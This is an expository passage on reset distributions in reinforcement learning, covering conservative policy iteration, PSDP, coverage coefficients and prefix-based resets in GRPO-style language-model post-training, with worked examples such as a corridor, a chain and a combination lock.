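# Resetting a policy to off-policy states in reinforcement learning, from PSDP and Go-Explore to language-model post-training

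## Policies, episodes and resets

Reinforcement learning methods train a computer program by trial and error. The program acts in an environment, such as a video game, a robot's workspace or a half-finished text, receives a numerical reward, and changes its behaviour to collect more. Training is divided into episodes, which usually start at the beginning of the task, such as the opening screen of the game, the robot's arm at rest, or the first word of an answer. When a task rewards only the finished result and success takes many correct steps in a row, nearly all episodes that start from the beginning fail, so the program has little to learn from.

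In a reset, the trainer starts the program partway through the task, in a state that another program, a person or an earlier version of the same program has reached, and the program acts on its own from there. The theory behind this dates from 2002 and 2003. Researchers applied the idea first to games and robotics, and later to language models. Whether resets help depends on where the starting states come from, how much of the task they cover, and whether skill learned in the middle of a task carries over to its beginning, where the program must start after training.

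### States, actions and values

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process, described in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Agarwal, Jiang and colleagues, 2022). A state s describes the situation at one moment in enough detail that predicting what comes next requires no earlier history. An action a is one of the choices available in that state. After each action, the environment returns a reward and a next state, possibly at random. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state, and the horizon H is the number of steps in an episode.

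Agarwal and colleagues use navigation on a grid as their first example. A smaller example is a corridor of five squares in a row, numbered 0 to 4. Every episode starts on square 0 and lasts four steps, so H = 4. Each step moves one square left or right, except that a step left from square 0 changes nothing. The reward is 1 if the episode ends on square 4 and 0 otherwise. An untrained policy steps left or right with equal probability. It must step right all four times to reach square 4, so it succeeds in one episode out of 16 on average.

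The value V(s) is the average total reward a policy collects from state s onwards. It is 1/16 at the start of the corridor and 1/2 on square 3 with one step left. The action value Q(s, a) is the average total reward from taking action a in s and then following the policy. On square 3 with one step left, it is 1 for right and 0 for left. The advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), measures how much better an action is than the policy's average behaviour in the same state. Here it is +1/2 for right and −1/2 for left. Most training methods raise the probability of actions with positive advantage and lower the probability of the rest.

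The visitation distribution, which also matters for resets, is how often a policy passes through each state when episodes begin at the ordinary start. After three steps, the untrained policy is on square 3 in one episode out of eight. In the other seven, it can no longer reach square 4, so the last step makes no difference.

Now suppose the trainer starts every episode on square 3 with one step to go. Each episode practises the decisive step, and the policy soon learns to go right there. Its success rate from square 0 rises only from 1/16 to 1/8, because it still has to reach square 3 by luck. A policy that keeps a separate entry for each square has learned nothing about squares 0, 1 and 2. The trainer draws starting states from the reset distribution, μ (called the restart or baseline distribution in older papers), and a well-chosen μ can save a great many samples.

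### Starting from data and training on it

*Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes on-policy from off-policy learning by who produced the trajectories, the records of states and actions. On-policy learning updates a policy on trajectories that the current policy has just generated. Off-policy learning uses trajectories from elsewhere, such as human demonstrations, another model's answers, or attempts by an earlier version of the learner. Separately, training is online if it keeps gathering fresh experience and offline if it works from a fixed dataset. A training run that gathers new attempts every hour and also replays last week's is online and partly off-policy.

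Off-policy data can serve as a training target. Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of every recorded action. Off-policy reinforcement learning also uses the reward, and corrects for the change of policy with an importance weight, which is the current policy's probability for the recorded actions divided by their probability under the policy that produced them. Over a long sequence, this weight is a product of one ratio per action, so it can become extremely small or large. With 100 actions, it is about 0.00003 if every ratio is 0.9 and nearly 14,000 if every ratio is 1.1. Trainers can clip the weights or apply them one action at a time, which makes the update more stable but biases it. In *Reuse your FLOPs*, Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026) found problems with both methods when the recorded solutions were very improbable under the model being trained. Fine-tuning on a small set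 of these solutions made the model's output far less varied, which limited exploration in later reinforcement learning, and importance weighting gave noisy, unstable updates.

The same data can instead be used only to set the starting state. The recorded actions bring the episode to some state (the roll-in), the current policy acts from there (the roll-out), and the update uses only the roll-out. Setlur and colleagues' PrefixRL does this for language models by masking the gradient on the supplied text. Every action in the update is then on-policy, so no importance weight is needed even though the starting state is off-policy.

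Imitating a recorded walk down the corridor would teach the policy to go right on every square, including the first. Starting from the walk's third square teaches it only what to do from there on. A reset avoids the mismatch in actions but creates one in states, because the policy now practises on squares it would seldom reach from the ordinary start.

### Text generation as a decision process

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) maps this process onto the terms above in the standard way. The policy is the model, the state is the prompt plus all tokens so far, and an action is the choice of the next token. The transition appends that token deterministically. The ordinary start is a prompt alone. The probability of a whole answer is the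 product of the model's probabilities for each token in turn.

Chang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Dataset Reset Policy Optimization for RLHF* that resets are unusually easy with a language model, because returning to a state only means feeding the model a partial sentence and letting it continue. They added resets to proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard training algorithm, without needing extra computation or memory. By the usual estimate, a model with N parameters performs about 2ND arithmetic operations to process D tokens, whether it reads or writes them. Feeding 2,000 tokens to a model with 8 billion parameters therefore takes about 32 trillion operations, no more than having the model write the same passage.

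Setlur and colleagues give a problem that illustrates such a state. The task is to count the ways to colour the eight vertices of a cube black or white so that any vertex whose three neighbours all share a colour has that colour too. Of the 256 colourings, 118 qualify. Suppose a correct trace, a complete written attempt with all its reasoning, is 5,000 tokens long, and the trainer attaches the first 40%, or 2,000 tokens, to the problem. These tokens are the prefix, and the problem and prefix together make a prefixed problem. The prefix goes after the marker that opens the model's turn, so the model continues it as its own unfinished reasoning. The model's first action is token 2,001. A program compares the final answer with 118 and awards 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, which makes this a verifiable reward. Preference-based training uses a learned reward model instead.

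The printed trace for this problem begins by restating the condition as two forbidden patterns, a white vertex with three black neighbours and a black vertex with three white ones. It then confirms that the two single-colour cubes are allowed. Next it colours the origin black and its three neighbours white. This already breaks the rule, but the colouring continues, and the trace reaches a contradiction only several vertices later. A state from someone else's attempt can thus contain both a useful reformulation and a mistake, and the policy has to handle both.

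### What an environment permits

Not every environment allows a return to an arbitrary state. *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Krishnamurthy, Li and Sekhari, 2025) defines several types of access. With ordinary episodes, which the paper calls online reinforcement learning, the learner submits a policy and receives a trajectory that begins from the task's own starting distribution. A local simulator also lets the learner restart from any state it has already encountered. With μ-resets, the learner may begin either at the ordinary start or at a state drawn from a supplied distribution μ_h, one for each step h. Hybrid resets, which the paper introduces, combine μ-resets with a local simulator. A generative model returns a sampled reward and next state for any state-action pair, whether or not the learner has visited it.

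| Access | Game emulator | Physical robot | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary episodes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Local simulator | Yes, by restoring a saved state | Only approximately | Yes, by feeding the text back in |
| μ-resets | Yes, given a stock of saved states | Only for positions that someone can set up | Yes, given a stock of partial texts |
| Hybrid resets | Yes | Only approximately | Yes |
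| Generative model | Rarely, since few arbitrary states are valid | No | Yes, since any string of tokens is a state |

In *Sample Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning via Local Planning*, Yin, Thiagarajan and colleagues (2023) reset Atari games by copying the emulator's full internal state and restoring it later. Their learner sees the last four frames of the game at once, so they have to save those frames too, or the restored state would differ from the original. They also explain that generative access is rare outside theory because a learner would have to know which positions and velocities of a robot arm are physically possible, or which images are valid frames of a game. Resetting only to states the learner has already visited avoids this problem, because those states are known to be valid.

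Resetting a real robot to an earlier state is hard. Someone can put the arm back in a given pose, but nobody can exactly restore the speed of a sliding object or the way a cloth was folded, so robotics researchers mostly use resets in simulation. Language models have a milder version of this problem when they run code or edit files, because part of the state then lies outside the text, and feeding the text back in does not undo the edits.

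*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the generative model to Kearns and Singh in 1999 and explains that theorists like it because free choice of state separates the problem of learning from the problem of exploring. A language-model trainer can also start from any prefix, but this freedom is of limited use on its own. Almost all of the vast number of possible 2,000-token prefixes are gibberish, so the trainer still needs a source of states worth starting from.

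Most reinforcement learning algorithms don't reset to chosen states, even when they train in a simulator that would allow it. Researchers who do use such resets usually confine them to training. In *The Power of Resets in Online Reinforcement Learning*, Mhammedi, Foster and Rakhlin (2024) require a final policy that runs without the simulator, and they measure it from the ordinary start. They cite Go-Explore, a system for difficult Atari games, as a success for local simulators. The Go program AlphaGo used its simulator during play as well as in training.

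### The group baseline and its zero update

Policy-gradient methods use rewards to change the policy. In their simplest form, the model writes an answer, and the update shifts the parameters in the direction that makes this answer more probable, by an amount proportional to the reward. This update is correct on average but very noisy. Subtracting a baseline from the reward reduces the noise without changing the average update, as long as the baseline does not depend on the action. The average stays the same because the probabilities of all actions in a state sum to 1, so their gradients sum to 0, and they still sum to 0 when each is multiplied by the same baseline.

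A good baseline is the value of the state. PPO trains a second network to estimate it. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), now a common choice for training on verifiable rewards, does without that network: the model makes n attempts at the same problem, and their average reward serves as the baseline. For attempt i with reward r_i,

A_i = r_i − (r_1 + … + r_n) / n

update = (1/n) × the sum over attempts of A_i × the gradient of the log-probability of attempt i.

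Since each attempt contributes to its own baseline, the average update is multiplied by (n − 1)/n, which is harmless. Mishra and colleagues stress another consequence, that every token in an attempt receives the same advantage, whether it belongs to the decisive step or to filler. When a prefix is attached, only the tokens after it receive that advantage.

When k of n attempts succeed, the formula gives each success an advantage of 1 − k/n and each failure −k/n. With two successes in eight attempts, the average reward is 0.25, so the two correct attempts get +0.75 each and the six wrong ones −0.25 each, and the update moves probability from the wrong attempts towards the correct ones. If all eight fail or all eight succeed, each reward equals the average, so every advantage is 0 and the update is zero.

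The original GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. When the rewards are identical, this would mean dividing zero by zero, so implementations add a small constant to the denominator, which makes the result exactly 0 (*DeShortcut-Align*, 2026). Some versions include a KL penalty for drifting from a reference model. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) notes that this penalty still acts on a group with identical rewards, but it contains no information about how to solve the problem.

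The failures may differ a good deal. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) describes a group of eight failed attempts at one programming task. Four reached the 8,192-token limit without calling the code interpreter, a fifth hit a limit after a single failed call, and three used the interpreter to the end and settled on a flawed algorithm. A person could learn something from each attempt, but the group-relative update is zero for all eight.

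In *Train Less, Learn More*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) found that more than 35% of problems gave no signal in their training runs with models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. One common remedy is to discard these problems and draw others. At a rate of 35%, filling a batch then requires sampling about 1.5 times as many problems, and the discarded problems remain as hard as before.

A problem's difficulty for a model depends on how many attempts the model gets, and is usually measured by pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k. Setlur and colleagues call a problem hard when pass@512 is close to zero. Even a much easier problem can stall training. With p = 1/1,000, all eight attempts in a group of eight fail 99.2% of the time, and an even chance of at least one success requires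 about 690 attempts.

A reset changes p, whereas making more attempts only raises the chance of at least one success. If starting from a prefix raised the success rate on this problem to 30%, all eight attempts would fail only 5.8% of the time and would almost never all succeed. About 94% of groups would then produce an update, compared with 0.8% from the ordinary start.

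## Why the starting distribution matters: conservative policy iteration and PSDP

The zero update was known long before language models. *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (Kakade and Langford, 2002) illustrates it with a chain of n states, where the learner starts at the left end and the only reward is at the right end. In every state, two of the three actions move the learner one state left and the other moves it one state right. A policy that picks actions at random tends to drift away from the reward, and needs 3(2^n − n − 1) steps on average to reach it. For n = 50, that is about 3.4 × 10^15 steps, which would take 107 years on a simulator running a million steps per second.

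### Why the gradient is zero until the first reward

The formula adds up the average number of steps needed to cross from each state to the next. In the leftmost state a leftward action changes nothing, so the random policy leaves it after three steps on average. From the second state the policy usually moves back first and has to repeat the earlier crossing. Each later crossing takes an average of three steps plus twice the average for the previous one, which gives 3, 9, 21, 45 and so on. The total roughly doubles with each state added to the chain.

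A policy-gradient method learns nothing during this wait. The gradient it needs is a sum over states and actions:

gradient = sum over s and a of d(s) × (gradient of π(a | s)) × Q(s, a)

Here d(s) is the policy's visitation distribution. The learner estimates Q from the rewards it collects, which are all zero until it first reaches the right end, so every term in its gradient estimate is zero until then. Kakade and Langford note that zero is quite an accurate estimate of the gradient's size, because the true gradient is tiny. But a zero estimate doesn't give the learner the gradient's direction, which it needs.

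Importance weights don't fix the method. Suppose a recorded walk goes right 49 times in a row. The random policy would produce this walk with probability (1/3)^49, or about 4 × 10^−24. Importance weighting multiplies the walk's reward by this probability, so the update practically vanishes. If the recording policy goes right only most of the time, it will occasionally produce a walk that keeps turning back. Such a walk is far more likely under the random policy than under the recording policy, so its weight is exponentially large and the estimate becomes extremely noisy.

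The same problem can arise without a long chain. Kakade and Langford's other example has two states, i and j, and in each the policy can stay or move to the other. Staying in j gives the highest reward, but staying in i also gives some. The initial policy spends 80% of its time in i. Because the gradient weights each state by how often the policy visits it, the policy mostly learns to stay in i. It then visits j less often, which slows learning there even more. In the simulation, the share of time in j fell from 0.2 to as little as 10^−7, while the average reward plateaued for a long time.

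### Training under one distribution, judging under another

In both examples, the difficulty is that the weight d(s) is smallest in the states where the policy most needs to improve. Kakade and Langford change this weight by giving the learner μ-resets. Kakade (2003), in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning*, argues that assuming such resets is realistic even for physical equipment, which can often be set up in roughly the same range of states each time.

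There are now two objectives:

η_D(π) = the average value of π when episodes start from D, the task's own start

η_μ(π) = the average value of π when episodes start from μ

The trainer wants a high η_D but optimizes η_μ. If μ is uniform over the 50 states of the chain, one restart in 50 puts the learner next to the reward, and a random action then reaches it one time in three. The first reward should take no more than about 150 restarts on average, even if each lasts only one step.

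An optimal policy is best from every state, so it maximizes both objectives. But a trainer usually searches a restricted class of policies, which may not contain an optimal one. The policy in the class with the highest η_μ can then do badly from the true start, because it gives up performance there to do better in states that hardly matter to the task. Kakade and Langford therefore had to prove that progress under μ carries over to D.

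### Conservative policy iteration

Kakade and Langford discount future rewards instead of fixing the length of an episode. They multiply a reward that arrives t steps in the future by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. The horizon is then effectively 1/(1 − γ), so γ = 0.99 corresponds to roughly 100 steps. They also multiply all values by 1 − γ, which keeps the values between 0 and R, the largest possible reward for one step.

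The standard way to improve a policy is to estimate its values and switch, in every state at once, to the action that looks best. This greedy update is safe when the estimates are exact. If they can be wrong by up to ε in any state, the new policy may be worse than the old one by as much as 2γε/(1 − γ). With R = 1, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, this comes to 1.98, more than the whole range of possible values. The new policy may go straight to the few states where the estimates are too high and keep making the same mistake.

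Conservative policy iteration (CPI) makes a smaller change. It finds a candidate policy π′ and mixes a little of it into the current policy:

π_new(a | s) = (1 − α) π(a | s) + α π′(a | s)

At each step, the new policy follows the candidate with probability α and the current policy otherwise. CPI judges a candidate by its policy advantage 𝔸, which is the average advantage of the candidate's actions over the states that the current policy visits when it starts from μ. A candidate can choose badly in some states and still have a positive 𝔸.

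The improvement theorem gives a minimum for the gain:

η_μ(π_new) − η_μ(π) ≥ α/(1 − γ) × [𝔸 − 2αγm / (1 − γ(1 − α))]

Here m is the size of the candidate's largest average advantage, positive or negative, in any single state. The first time the new policy follows the candidate in an episode, it is in a state that the old policy would also have reached, so 𝔸 correctly predicts the average benefit. After that, the new policy may reach states that the old policy rarely visited, where 𝔸 doesn't predict the benefit. The term with m accounts for this risk and shrinks with α, so a small enough step always helps if 𝔸 is positive.

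Setting α = (1 − γ)𝔸/(4R) guarantees a gain of at least 𝔸²/(8R). These updates are very small. With R = 1, γ = 0.99 and 𝔸 = 0.1, the new policy follows the candidate on average once in 4,000 time steps, and the guaranteed gain is 0.00125.

The full algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Find a candidate whose policy advantage is within ε of the best possible. A regression that predicts advantages with an average error below ε/2 is good enough.
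2. Estimate the candidate's policy advantage to within ε/3, using restarts from μ.
3. If the estimate is below 2ε/3, stop and return the current policy.
4. Otherwise, mix in the candidate and go back to step 1.

For each sample in step 2, the learner starts from a state drawn from μ and follows the current policy, stopping at each step with probability 1 − γ. In the state where this roll-in stops, the learner takes a random action and then follows the current policy for the rest of the episode. This roll-out is used to estimate the value of that action in that state.

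Each pass through step 4 raises η_μ by at least ε²/(72R). Since η_μ can't exceed R, the algorithm stops within 72R²/ε² rounds, however many states the task has and whatever μ is.

The quality of the final policy does depend on μ. Kakade and Langford show this with an identity now known as the performance difference lemma. For an optimal policy π*,

η_D(π*) − η_D(π) = 1/(1 − γ) × the average of A_π(s, a) over the states and actions that π* visits from D

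If no action that π* takes is much better than what π does in the same state, then π is nearly as good as π*. When CPI stops, it has made the available advantages small on average, but over the states that π visits from μ. An advantage in a state that π* visits 30 times as often may count 30 times as much. Allowing for the worst such mismatch gives the final bound:

η_D(π*) − η_D(π) ≤ 2ε/(1 − γ)² × the maximum over s of d*(s)/μ(s)

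where d* is the visitation distribution of π* from the true start. One factor of 1/(1 − γ) comes from the lemma. The other appears because only the first state of each episode is certain to come from μ, and the first state makes up a share 1 − γ of the discounted visits.

The maximum ratio is a concentrability coefficient, the usual measure of coverage in later theory. On the 50-state chain, it is at most 50 when μ is uniform. It is infinite when μ is the task's start distribution, because μ gives zero probability to 49 states that the optimal policy passes through.

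The constants are too large for the guarantee to be directly useful in practice. With R = 1, γ = 0.99 and a perfect match between μ and d*, so that the ratio is 1, the bound is still larger than 1 unless ε is below 0.00005. At that value of ε, the limit on the number of rounds is about 29 billion. The theorem matters because neither the bound nor the limit on rounds grows with the size of the state space, whereas the wait on the chain grows exponentially.

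Kakade and Langford also point out that an update can't always improve both η_D and η_μ, because the large advantages may all lie in states that the policy seldom reaches from D. They suggest drawing some restarts from D and the rest from μ so that performance from the true start could also improve during training, but they don't prove a result for this mixture.

Practitioners adopted the small steps more widely than the restarts. The textbook by Agarwal and colleagues covers CPI in the same chapter as trust-region methods and PPO, which also limit how far each update moves the policy. More recently, *Variance-Reduced Conservative Policy Iteration* (Agarwal, Bullins and Singh, 2023) reduced the number of samples CPI needs to reach a local optimum from the order of 1/ε⁴ to 1/ε³.

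### PSDP learns the last step first

CPI avoids the damage of a greedy update by changing the policy slightly at every time step. A year later, Bagnell, Kakade and colleagues introduced PSDP in *Policy search by dynamic programming*. PSDP makes full greedy changes, but to only one time step at a time. It is for tasks with a fixed number of steps T and produces a separate decision rule for each step, π_0 to π_{T−1}, so the policy can choose different actions in the same state early and late in an episode.

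The trainer supplies a class Π of possible rules and a list of baseline distributions, μ_0 to μ_{T−1}. Each μ_t is a guess at where a good policy would be at step t. The algorithm is then a single loop:

for t = T − 1, T − 2, …, 0:

choose as π_t the rule in Π with the highest average value, when the episode starts at step t in a state drawn from μ_t, the rule picks one action, and π_{t+1}, …, π_{T−1} pick the rest

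The first line makes the loop run backwards. On the first pass, only one action remains in the episode, so the learner finds which action earns the most reward in states drawn from μ_{T−1}. On the next pass, it starts one step earlier, tries an action and follows the rule it has just learned until the episode ends. At every step, the rules for later steps are already final, so the learner tests each action with the same continuation that the finished policy will use.

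Each pass is a supervised learning problem. When there are two actions, Bagnell and colleagues draw a set of states from μ_t and run several roll-outs from each state with each action. They label each state with the action that did better, weight the example by how much better it did, and train a standard classifier, such as logistic regression, to predict the labels. This procedure has to return to the same state several times. Kakade's version needs only μ-resets, because it tries a single random action from each state it draws.

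A combination lock illustrates how many tries the backward order can save. The lock takes 20 steps, with two possible actions at each. One wrong action jams it for the rest of the episode, and the learner finds out only at the end whether the lock has opened. Only one of the 2^20 action sequences opens it, so guessing from the start succeeds on average once in 1,048,576 tries.

Now suppose the trainer can reset the lock to any point along the correct path. The learner starts with 19 correct actions already in place and tries both options for the last one, which takes two trials. It then starts with 18 in place, tries both options for step 19 and finishes with the action it has just learned. Repeating this back to the first step takes 40 trials and only 420 actions in total.

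The order in which the learner uses the starting points matters as much as the resets. If it had the same 20 starting points but began with the first step, it would have to guess the other 19 actions each time, so even the right first action would open the lock only once in 524,288 trials on average. If the trainer instead draws starting points at random from the whole path, the learner still tends to learn the steps in backward order, because at first only episodes that start near the end succeed often enough for it to learn from them.

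### What a poor guess at μ costs

The lock example assumes that every reset is on the correct path. Bagnell and colleagues' main theorem covers the case where the baseline distributions μ_t are wrong. It compares PSDP's policy with any reference policy whose rules all belong to Π. Let P_t be the distribution of states that the reference policy reaches at step t. The mismatch, d_var, is the sum of |μ_t(s) − P_t(s)| over all states, averaged over the T steps. It is 0 if the distributions match at every step and 2 if they have no states in common at any step.

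Bagnell and colleagues scale values to lie between 0 and 1. For the lock, the value is just the probability of opening it. If each π_t comes within ε of the best rule in Π under μ_t, then

value of the reference policy − value of PSDP's policy ≤ Tε + T·d_var

The proof replaces PSDP's rules with the reference policy's rules one step at a time:

1. Let J_t be the value of a hybrid policy that follows the reference rules for the first t steps and PSDP's rules after that. J_0 is the value of PSDP's policy, and J_T is the value of the reference policy. The total loss is therefore the sum of the T differences J_{t+1} − J_t.
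2. The hybrids behind J_t and J_{t+1} behave identically before step t, so both reach that step with the state distribution P_t. They also behave identically after step t, when both use PSDP's rules. The difference J_{t+1} − J_t is thus the average benefit, over states from P_t, of using the reference rule instead of π_t for a single action.
3. If the states came from μ_t, this benefit would be at most ε. PSDP chose π_t to be within ε of the best rule in Π under exactly these conditions, and the reference rule is in Π.
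4. In any one state, the benefit lies between −1 and 1. Changing the distribution from μ_t to P_t can therefore raise its average by at most the sum over states of |μ_t(s) − P_t(s)|.
5. Adding up the T steps gives at most Tε from step 3 and T·d_var from step 4.

The backward order is essential to step 3, because PSDP tested π_t with the same later rules that appear in both hybrids.

The bound is informative only when the match is very close. No policy can lose more than 1, so with T = 20 the bound gives no information unless d_var is below 0.05, even if every rule is perfect for its μ_t. Because d_var counts misplaced probability twice, once where it is missing and once where it is surplus, the trainer must misplace less than 2.5% of the probability at each step. Kakade proved that the dependence on d_var can't be improved in the worst case, but expected the bound to be very loose in practice.

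The lock shows how loose the bound can be. Suppose that half of the resets at each step land on the correct path and the other half land where the lock has already jammed. Then d_var = 1 and the bound allows a loss of 20, which makes it meaningless. PSDP still finds the combination. Both actions fail when the lock has jammed, so those trials don't affect which action PSDP chooses, and the learner just needs about 80 trials on average instead of 40.

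A bound with a ratio, like CPI's, describes this case much better. If Π can choose the best action separately in each state, PSDP's average shortfall from the best action is at most ε under μ_t. If P_t never gives a state more than C times the probability that μ_t gives it, the shortfall under P_t is at most Cε, and the total loss is at most CTε. Here C is 2, and the loss goes to zero as the rules become exact. Unnecessary starting states therefore mostly slow training, whereas leaving out states that a good policy needs can ruin the result.

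PSDP depends on μ, but the number of samples it needs grows only polynomially with T and doesn't depend on the number of states. Kakade contrasts this with the earlier trajectory-tree method of Kearns, Mansour and Ng, which needs no μ but builds trees containing every possible sequence of actions. With two actions and 20 steps, each tree has over a million branches.

A good μ can even make a hard computational problem easy. When a robot has no memory and can't tell some of its states apart, finding its best policy is NP-hard, so an efficient method probably doesn't exist. PSDP finds this policy in polynomial time if the baseline distributions μ are the ones the policy would produce, but finding such a μ is then the hard part.

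### Mazes, a walking robot and two poles

Bagnell and colleagues tested PSDP on three mazes with this difficulty. The robot senses only whether the neighbouring squares are open, so many positions look the same to it. The score is the total number of steps to the goal from all starting squares.

| Maze | PSDP, uniform μ | PSDP, refined μ | Best fixed rule | Best possible with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
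| Hallway | 21 | 21 | Never arrives from some squares | 18 |
| McCallum's maze | 55 | 48 | Never arrives from some squares | 39 |
| Sutton's maze | 412 | 412 | 416 | At least 408 |

A fixed rule takes the same action in squares that look alike. In the hallway, where the goal is in the middle, such a rule sends the robot away from the goal if it starts on one side. PSDP's policy can change over time, so it moves right long enough to clear the left half and then moves left.

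To get the refined μ, Bagnell and colleagues ran PSDP once, recorded the states the resulting policy visited, and used them as the baseline distribution for another run. They state that this never makes the policy worse, and in McCallum's maze it saved seven steps.

The second test was a simulated two-legged robot without knees that swings along a bar, gripping it with one foot at a time. The policy sets the torque at the hip, and is rewarded for staying up and penalized for effort and for departing from a speed of 0.4 metres per second. A simpler policy search had already found a controller that could walk, and its trajectories served as μ. Starting from those states, PSDP learned a policy with a 31% lower penalty per step. It also learned to walk without sensory input, by replaying a fixed pattern of torques, though much less well.

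In the third test, a cart had to balance two poles by accelerating left or right. Bagnell and colleagues had no good policy to copy, so they drew starting states from a Gaussian centred on the balanced position. With 2,000 time steps and 5,000 samples per step, PSDP learned to balance both poles. At T = 2,000, the theorem's bound is uninformative unless d_var is below 0.0005, and a hand-picked Gaussian is very unlikely to match a good policy's state distribution that closely.

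These tests show that PSDP can work with crude baseline distributions. They are weaker evidence about how much the choice of μ matters, because only the maze tests compare different choices of μ and all the tasks are small simulations.

### How the two guarantees compare

*Approximate Policy Iteration Schemes* (Scherrer, 2014) adapts PSDP to discounted tasks without a fixed end, which makes it comparable to CPI. This version uses one reset distribution for all time steps, which is much easier to provide than a separate distribution for each. It keeps adding new rules to the front of the sequence, and the finished policy can run through the sequence repeatedly. In the table, which omits constant factors, C is the same maximum ratio d*(s)/μ(s) as in CPI's bound.

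| | CPI | PSDP without a fixed end |
|---|---|---|
| Loss compared with an optimal policy | Cε/(1 − γ)² | Cε log(1/ε)/(1 − γ)² |
| Number of iterations | 1/ε² | log(1/ε)/(1 − γ) |
| Memory | One stored policy per iteration | One stored policy per iteration |
| Final policy | Random mixture, the same at every step | No randomness, but changes from step to step |

CPI and PSDP have nearly the same loss, but PSDP needs exponentially fewer iterations. *On the Performance Bounds of some Policy Search Dynamic Programming Algorithms* (Scherrer, 2018) gives the limits on the number of iterations, with their constants. For rewards of at most 1, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the limits are 64.8 million iterations for CPI and 77 for PSDP.

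Original CPI was also slow in practice, taking several million iterations to stop on a problem with only 100 states because its step size was so cautious. When Scherrer had it search for a good step size at each iteration, it always converged in fewer than 20 iterations. On about 800 randomly generated problems, this version of CPI and PSDP did about equally well on average, and PSDP's results varied less. Both beat ordinary approximate policy iteration, which makes a full greedy update every time and whose guarantee depends on a worse ratio that can be infinite even when C is finite. Scherrer cautions that comparing algorithms at the same ε may be unfair, since a given ε could be harder to reach for one than for another.

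In every task, some choice of μ makes C finite, and C is exactly 1 if μ is the optimal policy's visitation distribution. Scherrer expects that a good expert in the field could estimate this distribution. *Reinforcement Learning Reductions Analysis*, a web page on the history of these methods, lists both CPI and PSDP as needing "an oracle to the optimal state distribution". For language models, Setlur and colleagues use prefixes of successful traces in place of the oracle.

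## Coverage assumptions and impossibility results

The guarantees for CPI and PSDP assume that the reset distribution μ covers the states a good policy visits, and that the policy class Π is rich enough for every improvement the algorithm has to make. Researchers have recently studied how many samples learning takes when one of these assumptions is weakened or removed. The number is often exponential in the horizon H, even with resets.

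### Measuring coverage

Suppose a task has two possible states at its second step, A and B, and the policy class Π contains two policies. One reaches A in 90% of episodes and B in 10%. The other reaches A in 20% and B in 80%.

The concentrability coefficient of a reset distribution μ is the largest ratio d(s)/μ(s) over all states, all steps and all policies in the class Π, where d is the policy's visitation distribution at that step. CPI's bound used the same ratio for an optimal policy only. Suppose there are two states, A and B, and two policies. At a given step, the first policy is in A with probability 0.9 and the second is in B with probability 0.8. If μ gives A and B equal probability, the coefficient for that step is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. If μ gives A probability 0.95, the coefficient is 0.8/0.05 = 16, although for the first policy alone it would be 0.1/0.05 = 2.

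The coverability coefficient is the smallest concentrability coefficient that any choice of μ could achieve. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Li, 2025) gives an equivalent definition that is easier to compute. For each step, it adds up, over all states, the highest probability with which any policy in Π reaches that state, and the coefficient is the largest of these totals. Here the largest total is 0.9 + 0.8 = 1.7, and a μ that draws A nine times for every eight draws of B achieves it. Low coverability means that a good reset distribution exists, but the trainer may not know what it is.

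### Realizability and completeness

A policy class is realizable if it contains an optimal policy. Suppose the best action is right in state A and left in state B. A class containing only "always left" and "always right" is not realizable, but adding "right in A, left in B" makes it realizable.

Policy completeness is a stronger condition than realizability. It requires that, whichever policy in Π controls the steps after step h, Π contains a single rule that picks the best action at step h in every state, given that continuation. Since an optimal policy is one possible continuation, a complete class is also realizable.

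A realizable class need not be complete. Suppose A and B are now states at the first of two steps, and right is best in both if the second step is played optimally. With a worse rule at the second step, right stays best in A but left becomes better in B. The class containing only "always left" and "always right" is then realizable but incomplete, because it lacks the best response to the worse rule. PSDP may need that response, because it learns the second step first, from a limited number of samples, and usually gets it slightly wrong.

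Krishnamurthy and colleagues state the modern guarantee for PSDP in these terms. With n episodes per step, A actions and a permitted failure probability δ, the rule PSDP chooses at each step is within ε_stat of the best rule in Π under μ, where ε_stat is of the order of √(A log(|Π|/δ)/n). The final policy satisfies

optimal value − value of PSDP's policy ≤ C·H·ε_stat + C × the sum over steps of the completeness error

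The completeness error at a step is the average loss, over states drawn from μ, from using the best single rule in Π instead of the best action in each state. If the class is complete, this error is zero and the number of samples needed is polynomial in C, H, A and 1/ε. Halving the final error quadruples the number of samples needed, as does doubling C. Squaring the number of policies only doubles it, because it is proportional to the logarithm of the number of policies.

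The theorem defines C over all policies in Π, but its proof uses the ratio only for the optimal policy. This difference matters for text.

If Π is only approximately complete, the error bound includes a completeness term that more samples can't reduce. This term is sometimes an artefact of the proof. *Convergence and Sample Complexity of First-Order Methods for Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that in some tasks a learner can converge to the best policy in the class even when the class contains no optimal policy.

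### PSDP fails in two steps

Krishnamurthy and colleagues use a two-step task to show that realizability and good coverage are not enough for PSDP to succeed. The layout below reproduces their numbers. Ordinary episodes start in a state s, where action 1 leads to a good state and action 0 to a poor one. The reset distribution for the first step draws s a quarter of the time and otherwise draws s′, a state that ordinary episodes never reach. In s′, action 0 leads to the good state and action 1 to a third state. The rewards at the second step are as follows, where γ is a very small positive number.

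| State at step 2 | Probability under μ | Reward for action 0 | Reward for action 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1/2 | 1 | 1 + γ |
| Poor | 1/2 | 0 | γ |
| Third state | 0 | 0 | 1 + γ |

Each rule in Π takes the same action in every state, though the action may differ between steps. Always taking action 1 is optimal from every state, so the class is realizable. The concentrability coefficient is 4, because s has probability 1 in ordinary episodes and 1/4 under μ.

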